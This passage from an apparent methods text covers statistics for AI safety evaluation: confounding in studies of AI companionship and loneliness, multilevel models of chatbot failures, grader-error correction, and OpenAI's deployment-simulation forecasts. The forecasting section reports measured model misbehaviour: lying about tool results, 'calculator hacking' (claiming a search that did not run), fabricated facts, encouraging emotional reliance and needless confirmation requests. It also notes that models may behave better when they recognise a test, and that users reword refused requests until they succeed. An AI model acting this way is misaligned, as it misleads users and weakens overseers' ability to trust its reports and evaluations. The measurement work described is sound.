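- AI friendship makes young people lonelier, perhaps by taking time from other friendships.
- Something else causes both, such as moving to a new town or having friends only online. Young people with online-only friends were more likely to use AI for companionship.
- AI friendship is more common in countries that are lonelier for other reasons. If the analysis combined all 16 countries without adjusting for these differences, it could show a link even if users and non-users were equally lonely within every country.
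- Young people in places where AI friends are common are lonelier whether or not they have one, because their peers are less available.
- People who readily admit to loneliness also readily admit to having an AI friend.

The researchers say they cannot tell from their findings whether loneliness leads to AI use, AI use affects social life, or other circumstances explain the link. More than one of these could be true.

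The result could hold even if AI friends reduce loneliness. Suppose the young people who choose an AI friend would score 6.0 on a loneliness scale without it and 5.5 with it, while everyone else scores 5.0. The AI friend helps, but its users are still lonelier than other people.

Comparing different people at one time also cannot show how one person changes. Kurz illustrates this with an example from the methodologist Ellen Hamaker. People who type faster tend to make fewer mistakes because they have more practice, but any one person makes more mistakes when typing faster than usual. In Kurz's simulated data, the correlation between speed and mistakes is about −0.7 across people and about +0.3 within each person. Similarly, people who talk to AI friends could be lonelier than others, yet feel less lonely in the weeks when they talk to these AI friends most. Researchers would have to survey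 the same people repeatedly to find out.

Confounding can also make AI look beneficial. Spark & Stitch Institute's *Getting Closer* describes another study of young people in which those who did not use AI were the most socially isolated. The largest group, who used AI often but within limits, had the strongest social lives. But the non-users also had the lowest socioeconomic status, so their isolation may have had little to do with AI.

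Randomized trials can show which way causation runs for individuals. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues found no effect of a chatbot's warmth on emotional or social health, which makes a large, rapid harm from AI companionship less likely. But its participants were adults, and both groups had a chatbot. The trial also could not detect a contextual effect, which would occur only if many people in the same school or town changed their behavior together.

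### National trends and AI adoption

Comparisons between countries are weaker evidence about individuals. In the Gallup survey, about 20% of young people in the United States, Canada and Britain used AI at least daily, compared with almost 40% in Brazil and around 35% in Japan and Italy. These countries also differ in income, family life and how people answer questions about their feelings. With only 16 countries, researchers can't practically adjust for more than a few such differences.

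Bias in such a comparison could be severe. Suppose the share of young people with an AI companion varied between countries with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points (an invented figure) around the average of 33%. The magnification factor would then be about 35, so confounding by country that added one percentage point to the apparent effect among individuals would add about 35 points to the effect estimated from country averages.

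A correlation across countries sometimes reverses among individuals or neighborhoods. In *Mind the level*, Kuppens and Pollet (2014) criticized an article that reported a correlation of −0.50 between religiosity and life satisfaction across nations. Studies of individuals generally find that religious people are more satisfied with their lives. The criticized article also reported more suicide in richer nations, but poorer neighborhoods almost always have more suicide than richer ones.

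Trends across a population can also be wrongly attributed to chatbots. *Life Ratings of Young Adults Down 20 Points Since 2010* (Witters, 2026) reports that the share of Americans under 30 whom Gallup classifies as "thriving" has fallen 20 points from its 2010 high. It is now 44%, according to *Fewer young Americans are ‘thriving,’ poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). A chart of this fall against the growth of chatbot use would not show that chatbots caused it. OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022, so it cannot explain any earlier decline, and the decline might have continued after 2022 without it.

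Any two things that move steadily in one direction will be correlated over time. Chatbot use has grown quickly since 2022, so it will correlate with nearly everything that has risen or fallen over the same years. In studies of disease, Morgenstern adds, changes in how doctors define or diagnose a condition can also create a false trend. He also warns that when nobody knows how long an exposure takes to have an effect, an analyst who tries several delays and keeps the one with the strongest correlation can easily be misled. A claim that AI use harms mental health "two years later" deserves suspicion if the analyst chose the two-year delay after seeing the data.

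A better approach compares changes across many places. Morgenstern describes a study of whether hard drinking water protects against heart disease. Researchers compared the change in water hardness in each of 83 British towns between 1948 and 1964 with the change in the town's death rate. Among middle-aged men, cardiovascular deaths rose less in towns where the water had become harder than in towns where it had become softer. Because each town was compared with itself, permanent differences between towns could not explain the result, though other changes during those years might.

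Researchers could similarly test whether loneliness rose faster in regions where chatbot use grew faster. Their estimate would still be of $b + c$, plus any bias from other changes in those regions, so a positive result would not prove that individual users had become lonelier. But the combined effect may be more useful to a government deciding whether to encourage AI use nationwide, if researchers can rule out confounding.

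Comparisons of groups can also suggest what to test in individuals. When the US National Cancer Institute mapped cancer deaths by county, it found that women's death rates from oral cancer were highest in the Southeast, while men's were highest in the urban Northeast. The pattern suggested that snuff, which many rural southern women used, might be a cause. Researchers then compared women with and without the disease, and the results supported the idea. Similarly, if people were becoming lonelier in regions where chatbot use was growing fast, researchers would have reason to follow individual users and non-users there.

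## Multilevel models for conversations, users and groups

Records of chatbot use have several levels, with turns belonging to conversations, conversations to users, and users to countries. For example, *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) describes a field experiment in which 9,586 users had 16,511 sessions, each with one or more rounds of messages. A multilevel model is a regression with a separate term for each level. It lets an analyst study conversations, users and countries together, without inferring a relationship at one level from data at another.

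### Why conversations from one user are not independent

Someone who asks a chatbot about their debts on Monday may well ask again on Thursday, in similar words and leaving out the same facts. The second conversation then adds less information than a conversation with someone new would. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how alike one user's conversations are. It is the share of all variation that lies between users:

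$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between users}}{\text{variance between users} + \text{variance within users}}$$

An ICC of 0 means that two conversations by the same user are no more alike than two by strangers, and an ICC of 1 means that each user's conversations all give the same result. If every user has $m$ conversations, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent conversations by a factor called the design effect, the same one that applied earlier to families of similar test prompts:

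$$1 + (m-1)\cdot\text{ICC}$$

Suppose 500 users have 20 conversations each and the ICC is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 10,000 conversations carry about as much information as 1,500 independent ones. Collecting more conversations from the same users would barely help, because the effective number cannot exceed 500/0.3, or about 1,700.

Some users are much more active than others. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes people who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. When activity is this uneven, $m$ should be the average weighted by conversations, $\sum m_j^2 / \sum m_j$, where $m_j$ is the number of conversations user $j$ had. If 99 users have one conversation each and one user has 101, the simple average is 2 but the weighted average is 51.5.

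A few heavy users can produce a false finding. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied whether people stop talking to a chatbot after it refuses a request. Models sometimes refuse a prompt and sometimes answer it, so Kireyev could compare what users did after a refusal with what they did after an answer to a nearly identical request. An analysis that treated conversations as independent would have found significant effects in 10 of 13 datasets. After allowing for repeated users, or for repeated prompts where the data did not identify users, only 7 datasets still showed significant effects.

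In one of the datasets that dropped out, refusals by GPT-3.5-turbo seemed to make users 8.2 percentage points more likely to continue. The 95% interval ran from 6.0 to 10.3 points when conversations were treated as independent, but from −5.9 to 22.2 when they were grouped by user. Grouping increased the standard error by a factor of 6.55, although users averaged only about three conversations each. If all users had been equally active, the increase would have been at most a factor of 1.7, so some people with more than 40 conversations must have strongly influenced the result. Kireyev traces the apparent effect to persistent users who kept retrying the refused request, often by sending an empty message. In another dataset, with about 20 conversations per user, grouping hardly widened the interval.

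For benchmarks whose questions come in related groups, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} (s_{ic}-\bar s)(s_{jc}-\bar s)$$

Here $SE$ is the ordinary standard error, $s_{ic}$ is the score on question $i$ in group $c$, and $\bar s$ is the average score. The added sum is positive when scores on questions in the same group tend to be above or below average together. The formula does not require groups of equal size or a separate estimate of the ICC. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, which implies an ICC of about 0.28.

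### Building the model

Clustered standard errors correct the uncertainty of an average but don't show where the failures are. A logistic multilevel model can do both. It describes the log-odds of failure, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, because adding terms to a probability directly could push it below 0 or above 1. An analyst can build the model in four steps:

1. Start with an intercept, $\beta_0$, which gives every conversation the same log-odds. A failure rate of 0.1% corresponds to −6.9.
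2. Add a user effect, $u_j$, which raises or lowers the log-odds in all of user $j$'s conversations. The model assumes that these effects follow a bell curve with an average of zero and estimates its standard deviation, $\sigma_u$.
3. Add a country effect, $v_k$, with its own standard deviation, $\sigma_v$.
4. Add terms for the task and the model version.

For conversation $i$ of user $j$ in country $k$, this gives

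$$\ln\frac{p_{ijk}}{1-p_{ijk}} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{advice}}\,A_{ijk} + \beta_{\text{new}}\,V_{ijk} + u_j + v_k$$

where $A$ is 1 for personal advice and 0 for everyday tasks, and $V$ is 1 for the new version and 0 for the old.

The earlier example of a chatbot that failed on 0.1% of everyday tasks and 1% of advice requests, and then improved by a fifth, corresponds to $\beta_0 = -6.9$, $\beta_{\text{advice}} = 2.3$ and $\beta_{\text{new}} = -0.22$. Raising $e$ to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio, which is close to a ratio of rates when failures are rare. For the same user, advice multiplies the odds of failure by $e^{2.3} \approx 10$ and the new version multiplies them by $e^{-0.22} \approx 0.8$. If $\sigma_u = 1$, a user one standard deviation above average has 2.7 times the odds of failure of an average user in the same country with the same task and version.

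Many studies need only part of a full multilevel model. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), each participant saw up to six pairs of online discussions and tried to identify the AI-generated one in each pair. The researchers fitted an effect for each participant, plus terms for the AI model and the length of the discussion.

### Partial pooling

Some countries will have too few conversations for a reliable failure rate of their own. Using each country's rate as it stands would give wild results for small countries, but using the overall rate for all of them would hide real differences. A multilevel model compromises through partial pooling. In a simplified version, the estimate for country $k$ is

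$$w_k\, r_k + (1-w_k)\,\bar r, \qquad w_k = \frac{n_k}{n_k + s^2/\tau^2}$$

where $r_k$ is the country's observed rate, $\bar r$ the overall rate, $n_k$ the number of conversations, $s^2$ the variance of a single result and $\tau^2$ the variance of the true rates between countries.

Suppose the overall failure rate is 2% and true rates vary between countries with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Then $s^2/\tau^2$ = 0.0196/0.0001 = 196, so a country with 196 conversations gets equal weight for its own rate and the overall one. With independent conversations and invented results:

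| Country | Conversations | Failures | Observed rate | Weight on observed rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 300 | 3.0% | 98% | 3.0% |
| B | 100 | 6 | 6.0% | 34% | 3.4% |
| C | 50 | 0 | 0.0% | 20% | 1.6% |

Partial pooling gives country C an estimated failure rate above zero despite its clean record, and it treats country B's six failures as only moderate evidence of a problem. These estimates are more accurate on average than separate estimates for each country, but they can be badly wrong for an exceptional group. If the AI model's true failure rate in country B is 6% because it handles the local language poorly, partial pooling will understate that rate until more data arrive. Adding a term for language to the multilevel model would help, since the estimate for B would then draw mainly on data from countries with the same problem.

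*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) applies multilevel models to AI evaluations at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The multilevel models are Bayesian, so they start from explicit assumptions about plausible values, called priors, and update them with data. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 47% of 1,257 coding questions right and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Averaging all the questions gives about 78%, because most tested reasoning. The multilevel model's overall estimate was roughly halfway between the two scores.

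Luettgau and colleagues say the simple average overstates performance. But the halfway figure gives coding and reasoning equal weight, which is also a choice. If 90% of a deployment's use were coding, the relevant average would be about 51%.

Evaluators can also use multilevel models to decide how much testing to do. The software in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) updates a hierarchical Bayesian model during an evaluation and stops testing an item or group once its estimate is precise enough. The remaining tests can then go to groups whose failure rates are still uncertain.

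### Failures spread over everyone or concentrated in a few

The standard deviation of the user effects, $\sigma_u$, shows how unequally users share the risk. In each row below, the average failure rate is 0.1% per conversation, but $\sigma_u$ differs:

| $\sigma_u$ | Failure rate of the median user | Share of failures among the riskiest 1% of users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.06% | 9% |
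| 2 | 0.014% | 35% |
| 3 | 0.0015% | 66% |

The shares are calculated as if everyone had the same number of conversations. A per-conversation evaluation would give 0.1% for every row. The study of disempowerment in Claude conversations did not follow users, so it could not distinguish these cases either.

The model estimates $\sigma_u$ from repeated failures with the same user. If the risk is the same for everyone, a user who has had one failure has a 0.1% chance of another in the next conversation. If $\sigma_u = 2$, that chance is about 2.9%. Estimating $\sigma_u$ therefore requires enough failures, and enough users with several conversations, to observe repeats.

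Statistical software often reports an ICC for the log-odds, which is $\sigma_u^2/(\sigma_u^2 + \pi^2/3)$ in a model with only user effects, or 0.55 when $\sigma_u = 2$. The design effect depends instead on the correlation between the yes-or-no results, which is only about 0.03 here. With 20 conversations per user, the design effect is therefore about 1.5, while using the log-odds ICC would wrongly give about 11.

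The right response depends on who the high-risk users are. They may be people in a crisis, who need better safeguards, or people deliberately trying to make the model misbehave, like some of the persistent users in Kireyev's data. Either group could produce a large $\sigma_u$, so someone has to examine their conversations to find out. The bell curve can also be a poor description of how users differ. If the AI fails constantly for one user in 1,000 and never for anyone else, a statistical model with two classes of user would fit better.

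The same approach works for test questions. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes an analysis of 22 language models that separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks. On word problems about tables, accuracy varied more from question to question, and the models answered each question fairly consistently. On logical fallacies, the models more often gave both right and wrong answers to the same question. An evaluator could not have distinguished these patterns by asking each question only once.

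### Comparing users with themselves

If long conversations fail more often than short ones, length may be causing the failures, or people with difficult problems may talk for longer. An ordinary multilevel model with a single coefficient for length does not separate these explanations, because it assumes that user effects are unrelated to length.

The economist Yair Mundlak proposed a remedy in 1978, which was to add each unit's average to the regression. Andrew Bell and Kelvyn Jones argued in 2015 for a version that is easier to read:

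$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_W\,(x_{ij} - \bar x_j) + \beta_B\,\bar x_j + u_j$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the length of conversation $i$ by user $j$, and $\bar x_j$ is that user's average. The within-user coefficient, $\beta_W$, compares each user's longer conversations with their shorter ones. The between-user coefficient, $\beta_B$, compares users whose average lengths differ. This is the regression used earlier for people within towns, applied one level down to conversations within users.

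With invented values of $\beta_W = 0.1$ and $\beta_B = 0.8$ per hour, a conversation that is an hour longer has 1.1 times the odds of failure for the same user, while users whose conversations average an hour longer have 2.2 times the odds. If the within-user relationship is causal, shortening every conversation by an hour would cut the odds of failure by about 10%. A developer who relied on the comparison between users would expect a cut of 55%.

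Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied when users question a chatbot's answer, by asking for evidence or disputing it. Users who had questioned the previous answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next one. Comparing turns within the same conversation changed this difference to −2.9 points. Most of the original relationship therefore came from differences between conversations, because some contain a lot of questioning throughout.

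The negative sign is probably an artifact. In a short conversation, a turn with more questioning than the conversation's average must be balanced by turns with less, which pushes the estimate below zero even if the turns are unrelated. The estimate was +3.9 points among conversations with at least ten relevant exchanges, and +7.6 points among those with at least five after a correction for short conversations. So questioning one answer may make users somewhat more likely to question the next, but by much less than 25.5 points.

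Separating lasting differences between people from changes within each person takes enough measurements of each person. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times. The researchers tried a model that makes this separation, but the software could not find a stable solution. We can't tell from the simpler model they reported whether a student becomes lonelier after getting more chatbot support than usual, or whether students who rely on chatbots differ from others throughout.

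Effects can also vary between users. In the five-day trial of relationship advice by Akbulut and colleagues, the multilevel model allowed both starting closeness to the chatbot and its trend across sessions to differ between participants. The trends had a standard deviation of about 0.35 points per session, so the average trend would describe many participants poorly.

An interaction between levels can help explain such variation. To test whether a new version works as well for teenagers as for adults, an analyst adds the product of version, which belongs to the conversation, and age group, which belongs to the user:

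$$\beta_{\text{new}} V_{ij} + \beta_{\text{teen}} T_j + \beta_{\text{both}} V_{ij} T_j$$

If $\beta_{\text{new}} = -0.5$ and $\beta_{\text{both}} = 0.7$, the new version multiplies the odds of failure by 0.61 for adults, but by $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$ for teenagers. If few users are teenagers, the overall failure rate would still drop. Even without an interaction term, the same odds ratio can mean different benefits for different groups. Halving the odds prevents about ten times as many failures per conversation in a group where 1% of conversations fail as in one where 0.1% do.

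### From the sample to the population

The users in a sample rarely match the population. Poststratification corrects for this by applying the earlier standardization formula to estimates from a multilevel model. The analyst divides the population into cells, such as each combination of country, age group and task, and weights each cell's estimated failure rate, $\hat p_c$, by the size of the cell, $N_c$. With 20 countries, four age groups and six tasks there are 480 cells, so a sample of 10,000 conversations averages only about 21 per cell. Raw rates from such small cells would be too noisy to use, but partial pooling lets the analyst estimate a rate for every cell.

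The sizes $N_c$ can be numbers of users or of conversations. Suppose 10% of users account for 60% of conversations, and the model fails in 1% of their conversations and 0.1% of everyone else's. The model then fails in 0.64% of all conversations, but the average of the users' individual failure rates is 0.19%. The first figure helps predict the number of failures, while the second is the risk per conversation for a randomly chosen user.

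To calculate each $\hat p_c$, the analyst averages the predicted probabilities over the whole distribution of user effects. A common mistake is to set the user effect to zero, which gives the risk for a typical user instead of the average risk. With $\sigma_u = 2$, a typical user's failure rate of 0.014% corresponds to an average of 0.1%, so a developer who used the typical user's rate to forecast failures would expect about one seventh of the true number. The average is higher because raising the log-odds by two increases the failure rate much more than lowering them by two reduces it.

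Poststratification can adjust only for the traits that define its cells. Kireyev's data come from two research collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, whose users are more likely than the general public to be enthusiasts and testers. Weighting by country and age would not correct for that. The estimates also varied with the sample. A refusal by the same version of GPT-4o reduced the chance of another message by 7.6 percentage points in ordinary WildChat traffic and by 2.9 points in a sample chosen for risky requests. Kireyev attributes the gap to the different users, but its size is uncertain. If the two samples are independent, a 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.5 to 10 points.

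### Correcting for grader error

All these models take the labels as correct, but graders make mistakes. A grader's sensitivity is the share of true failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable conversations that it passes. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%, the sensitivity 90% and the specificity 99%. Among 100,000 conversations:

| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
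| True failures | 100 | 90 |
| Acceptable | 99,900 | 999 |
| All | 100,000 | 1,089 |

About 92% of the flags are false, and the flagged rate of 1.089% is eleven times the true rate. A multilevel model fitted to these labels would mainly describe which users and countries trigger false alarms.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978, for medical screening tests. If $\pi$ is the true rate, the flagged rate is

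$$p = Se\,\pi + (1-Sp)(1-\pi)$$

where $Se$ is the sensitivity and $Sp$ the specificity. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\hat\pi = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

In the example, this is (0.01089 − 0.01)/0.89 = 0.1%, the true rate. But the answer depends on knowing the specificity almost exactly:

| Specificity used in the correction | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 98.9% | −0.01% |
| 99.0% | 0.10% |
| 99.1% | 0.21% |

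An error of a tenth of a percentage point in specificity can double the estimate or make it negative. Estimating a specificity of 99% to within a tenth of a point, with 95% confidence, takes about 38,000 hand-labeled acceptable conversations. Sensitivity matters much less. Using 80% instead of 90% would change the corrected rate only from 0.10% to 0.11%.

Calibration sets are usually far smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points, and checked its judgments on 164 pairs. It was right about 91 of the 94 pairs that were not similar. The 95% interval for its specificity is roughly 91% to 99%, which may be good enough for measuring something common but is far too wide for estimating a failure rate of 0.1%. The researchers handled this uncertainty well by repeatedly resampling whole papers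 together with the grader's error rates, so their intervals reflected both clustering and grader error. For conversations, an analyst could resample whole users in the same way.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a method for choosing which cases people should label to narrow the interval. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when $Se + Sp - 1$ is small. Reusing a grader's measured error rates for a different model also assumes that the grader makes the same mistakes on both models, which may be false if, for example, one model phrases its refusals more vaguely.

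If the grader flags nothing, the flagged rate cannot be corrected for the grader's sensitivity. This happened with one batch of conversations in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out transactions for customers. Sensitivity also has to use the same unit as the rate it corrects. The study measured sensitivity per pattern of failure but calculated the flagged rate per turn, so it could correct the results for other batches only roughly.

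*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest has used a language model for more than a year to estimate daily how often people see content that breaks its rules. The company writes the grader's instructions mainly to avoid false alarms, because these distort a low rate more than missed violations do. It applies the correction when the false-alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, and has experts review influential cases before accepting a sudden rise as real. For rare failures, having people review every flag is often better than correcting for specificity. In the example, people would read 1,089 conversations instead of labeling 38,000, but they still would not find the ten failures that the grader missed.

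Adding more AI graders may not help much, because they can share the same errors. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had three leading models grade writing by 32 others. The graders ranked the 32 models almost identically (correlation 0.99) but agreed less on scores for individual pieces (ICC 0.67). All three praised a pitch for a for-profit tutoring company in China without noticing that the government had banned such businesses. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) shows that taking a majority vote can amplify shared mistakes. It reduces the error by up to 26.8% with a statistical model that separates quality from influences common to all the graders, such as a preference for long answers.

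A regression can also include the grader as a source of variation. *Skewed Score* (2025) jointly estimates the effects of the grader, the model being graded and their combination, which can reveal whether a grader favors its own answers. The order of grading can matter too. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) model graders whose score for one item depends on the previous item, and show that simple averages can then give misleading estimates of differences between groups.

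### Where multilevel models fall short

A within-user comparison controls for a user's stable traits, but not for changes in their life. Someone who loses a job may have longer conversations and ask harder questions in the same week, so the coefficient $\beta_W$ for length would partly measure the effect of losing the job. The user labels may also be wrong, because WildChat identifies users by IP address, and people can share an address or switch to a new one.

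Estimating how much groups differ requires data from many groups. Data from five countries provide little information about $\sigma_v$, even with a million conversations from each. The example with coding and reasoning questions had only two groups, so the estimated variation between kinds of task depended heavily on the prior. Clustered standard errors also tend to be too small with few groups.

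Models can change during data collection, sometimes without notice. The records for one of Kireyev's models, Vicuna-13b, cover versions 1.1 to 1.3, but nobody documented when the switch happened, so the analysis can't include a version term to separate them. Even a fixed version can behave differently as its users change. One version of GPT-4 Turbo refused 8.4% of the requests in its dataset in November 2023 and 25.4% in March 2024, apparently because people were asking for different things. User effects estimated early in data collection may therefore not apply months later.

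A multilevel model allows one user's conversations to resemble each other, but it normally assumes that what happens in one does not change the outcome of another. This assumption fails when a person learns from a refusal how to rephrase a request, or posts the successful wording online for others to copy. Clustered standard errors do not remove the resulting bias, as Kireyev acknowledges. When others copy the wording, users are also no longer independent of one another.

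## Estimating failure rates from real conversations

A multilevel model needs conversations to analyze, and a new AI model has none before its release. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, announced in June 2026, takes conversations that people had with the current model and has the new model write the next reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this method on releases in the GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026).

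### Replaying conversations with a new model

The method has five steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has been tracking.
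4. Add any new kinds to the list of tracked behaviors, freeze the grading instructions for each one, and grade the replies. The share of replies that show a behavior is the forecast of its rate.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations. Check whether the audit missed anything, whether each rate moved in the forecast direction, and how close each forecast was.

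Step 5 makes this different from an ordinary safety test because what happens after release can show that a forecast, such as 25 hateful replies per 100,000 turns, was wrong. It can't contradict a test score, such as a 97% pass rate on a set of difficult prompts.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and roughly 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4, the study tracked 20 behaviors. Eleven involved forbidden content, such as hate or unsafe answers about self-harm, and nine involved misaligned behavior, such as inventing a tool's results.

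The forecasts for earlier releases were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered final forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates.

### Forecasts from deliberately difficult prompts

OpenAI already had a test that might predict such changes. Its "Challenging Prompts" come from real conversations in which earlier models failed. If a new model does worse on these prompts than its predecessor, one might expect it to fail more often in deployment.

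The researchers compared the two methods on cases where the real rate of forbidden content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction of change right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the five cases that make up this difference concern extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to the difficult prompts on that subject, so those prompts could not show any change. Without extremism, the simulation's lead shrinks to 9 of 10 against 7 of 10. For changes smaller than 1.5-fold, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the difficult prompts in 9, both little better than chance.

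To turn a score on the difficult prompts into a rate, the researchers fitted a line for each kind of content,

$$\ln q = \alpha \ln x + \beta$$

where $x$ is the share of unsafe answers on the test and $q$ the real rate. They had only three earlier models to fit it to. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the difficult prompts about nonviolent crime, so the line predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 turns. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0. A set of old failures shows whether the new model has fixed them, but the new model may fail on other requests.

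The simulation did better on six of the nine kinds of content for which both methods gave a rate (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not say this confirms their hypothesis, because they had to correct an error in the difficult-prompt forecasts after seeing the results.

### Forecasting that nothing will change

A much cheaper method is to assume that the new model will fail exactly as often as the old one. Some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 turns, were:

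| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, and reusing the old rate would have missed a threefold increase. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. Calculator hacking was 21 times as common as the simulation predicted, while the old rate was off by a factor of about three.

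The researchers scored each forecast by how probable it made the real results. If a behavior occurs in $K$ of $N$ turns and the forecast rate is $p$, the score is

$$-\frac{K \ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)}{N}$$

and lower is better. By this measure the simulation had no overall advantage over assuming unchanged rates (p = 0.66). If neither method were better, chance alone would give the simulation a result at least this good about two-thirds of the time. The score gives most weight to common behaviors, and the poor forecast for fabricated facts cost the simulation slightly more than it gained on lying about tools.

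The paper emphasizes that the simulation came closer than the old rate for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, and for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. But a developer does not know before release which rates will change that much. For eight behaviors, the simulation forecast a rate at least 1.5 times higher or lower than GPT-5.2's actual rate, and it came closer than the old rate for only four of them. A large forecast change is therefore a reason to investigate, but not yet strong evidence that the change will happen.

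Across 60 forecasts for three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because the behaviors differ so much in frequency that any method that predicts far more fabricated facts than extremism will do well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the old rates.

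Still, OpenAI reports that the median error was only a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. That is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a rare one, which isn't possible from a score on difficult prompts alone.

### Why some forecasts missed

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated product differs from the real one, or because people's conversations change. Let $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ be the failure rate when GPT-5.4 replies to conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment, and $r(5.4)$ its real rate after release. Then

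$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}$$

The first factor on the right compares GPT-5.4's simulated replies with its real ones in conversations from its own deployment, so any difference comes from the simulation. The second compares its simulated replies in old conversations with those in the new ones, so any difference comes from the conversations. As an invented example, suppose the simulated rate is 12 in old conversations and 10 in new ones, and the real rate is 40. The factors are then 0.25 and 1.2, and the simulation accounts for nearly all of the error. The two factors can also offset each other, so a forecast can be accurate by luck.

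For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the simulation. If the simulation had reproduced the product perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product. They have since fixed it.

Changes in people's conversations contributed less, but they may matter more after a release that attracts new users or adds new abilities. Even during a single deployment, failure rates often varied more from week to week than from one model to the next. OpenAI also updated system prompts during these periods, so changes in use explain only part of the variation. The researchers now think sampling only the most recent conversations would have been better.

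OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that release, forecasts that GPT-5.6 Sol will produce 8.6 replies per 100,000 turns that violate the harassment policy, and that forbidden sexual content will rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. OpenAI now forecasts changes by comparing two simulations, so that errors common to both tend to cancel. When it simulated GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations, the median error was a factor of only 1.2.

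However, OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. Improving the method is worthwhile, but a forecast that nobody can check loses its main advantage over a test score. A developer could avoid this by keeping the old procedure running until it has checked the forecasts.

### Tests that look like real use

Models can sometimes recognize a test and may behave better when they do. Real conversations give them fewer clues. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the material in each of six groups of conventional evaluations. The clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py". Difficult prompts taken from real conversations should also contain fewer of these clues.

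Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files, websites and other software. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model supply the results of the agent's actions, using about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to the company's coding agent, Codex. At first, a model that compared real and simulated records picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had the original record, a copy of the code, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

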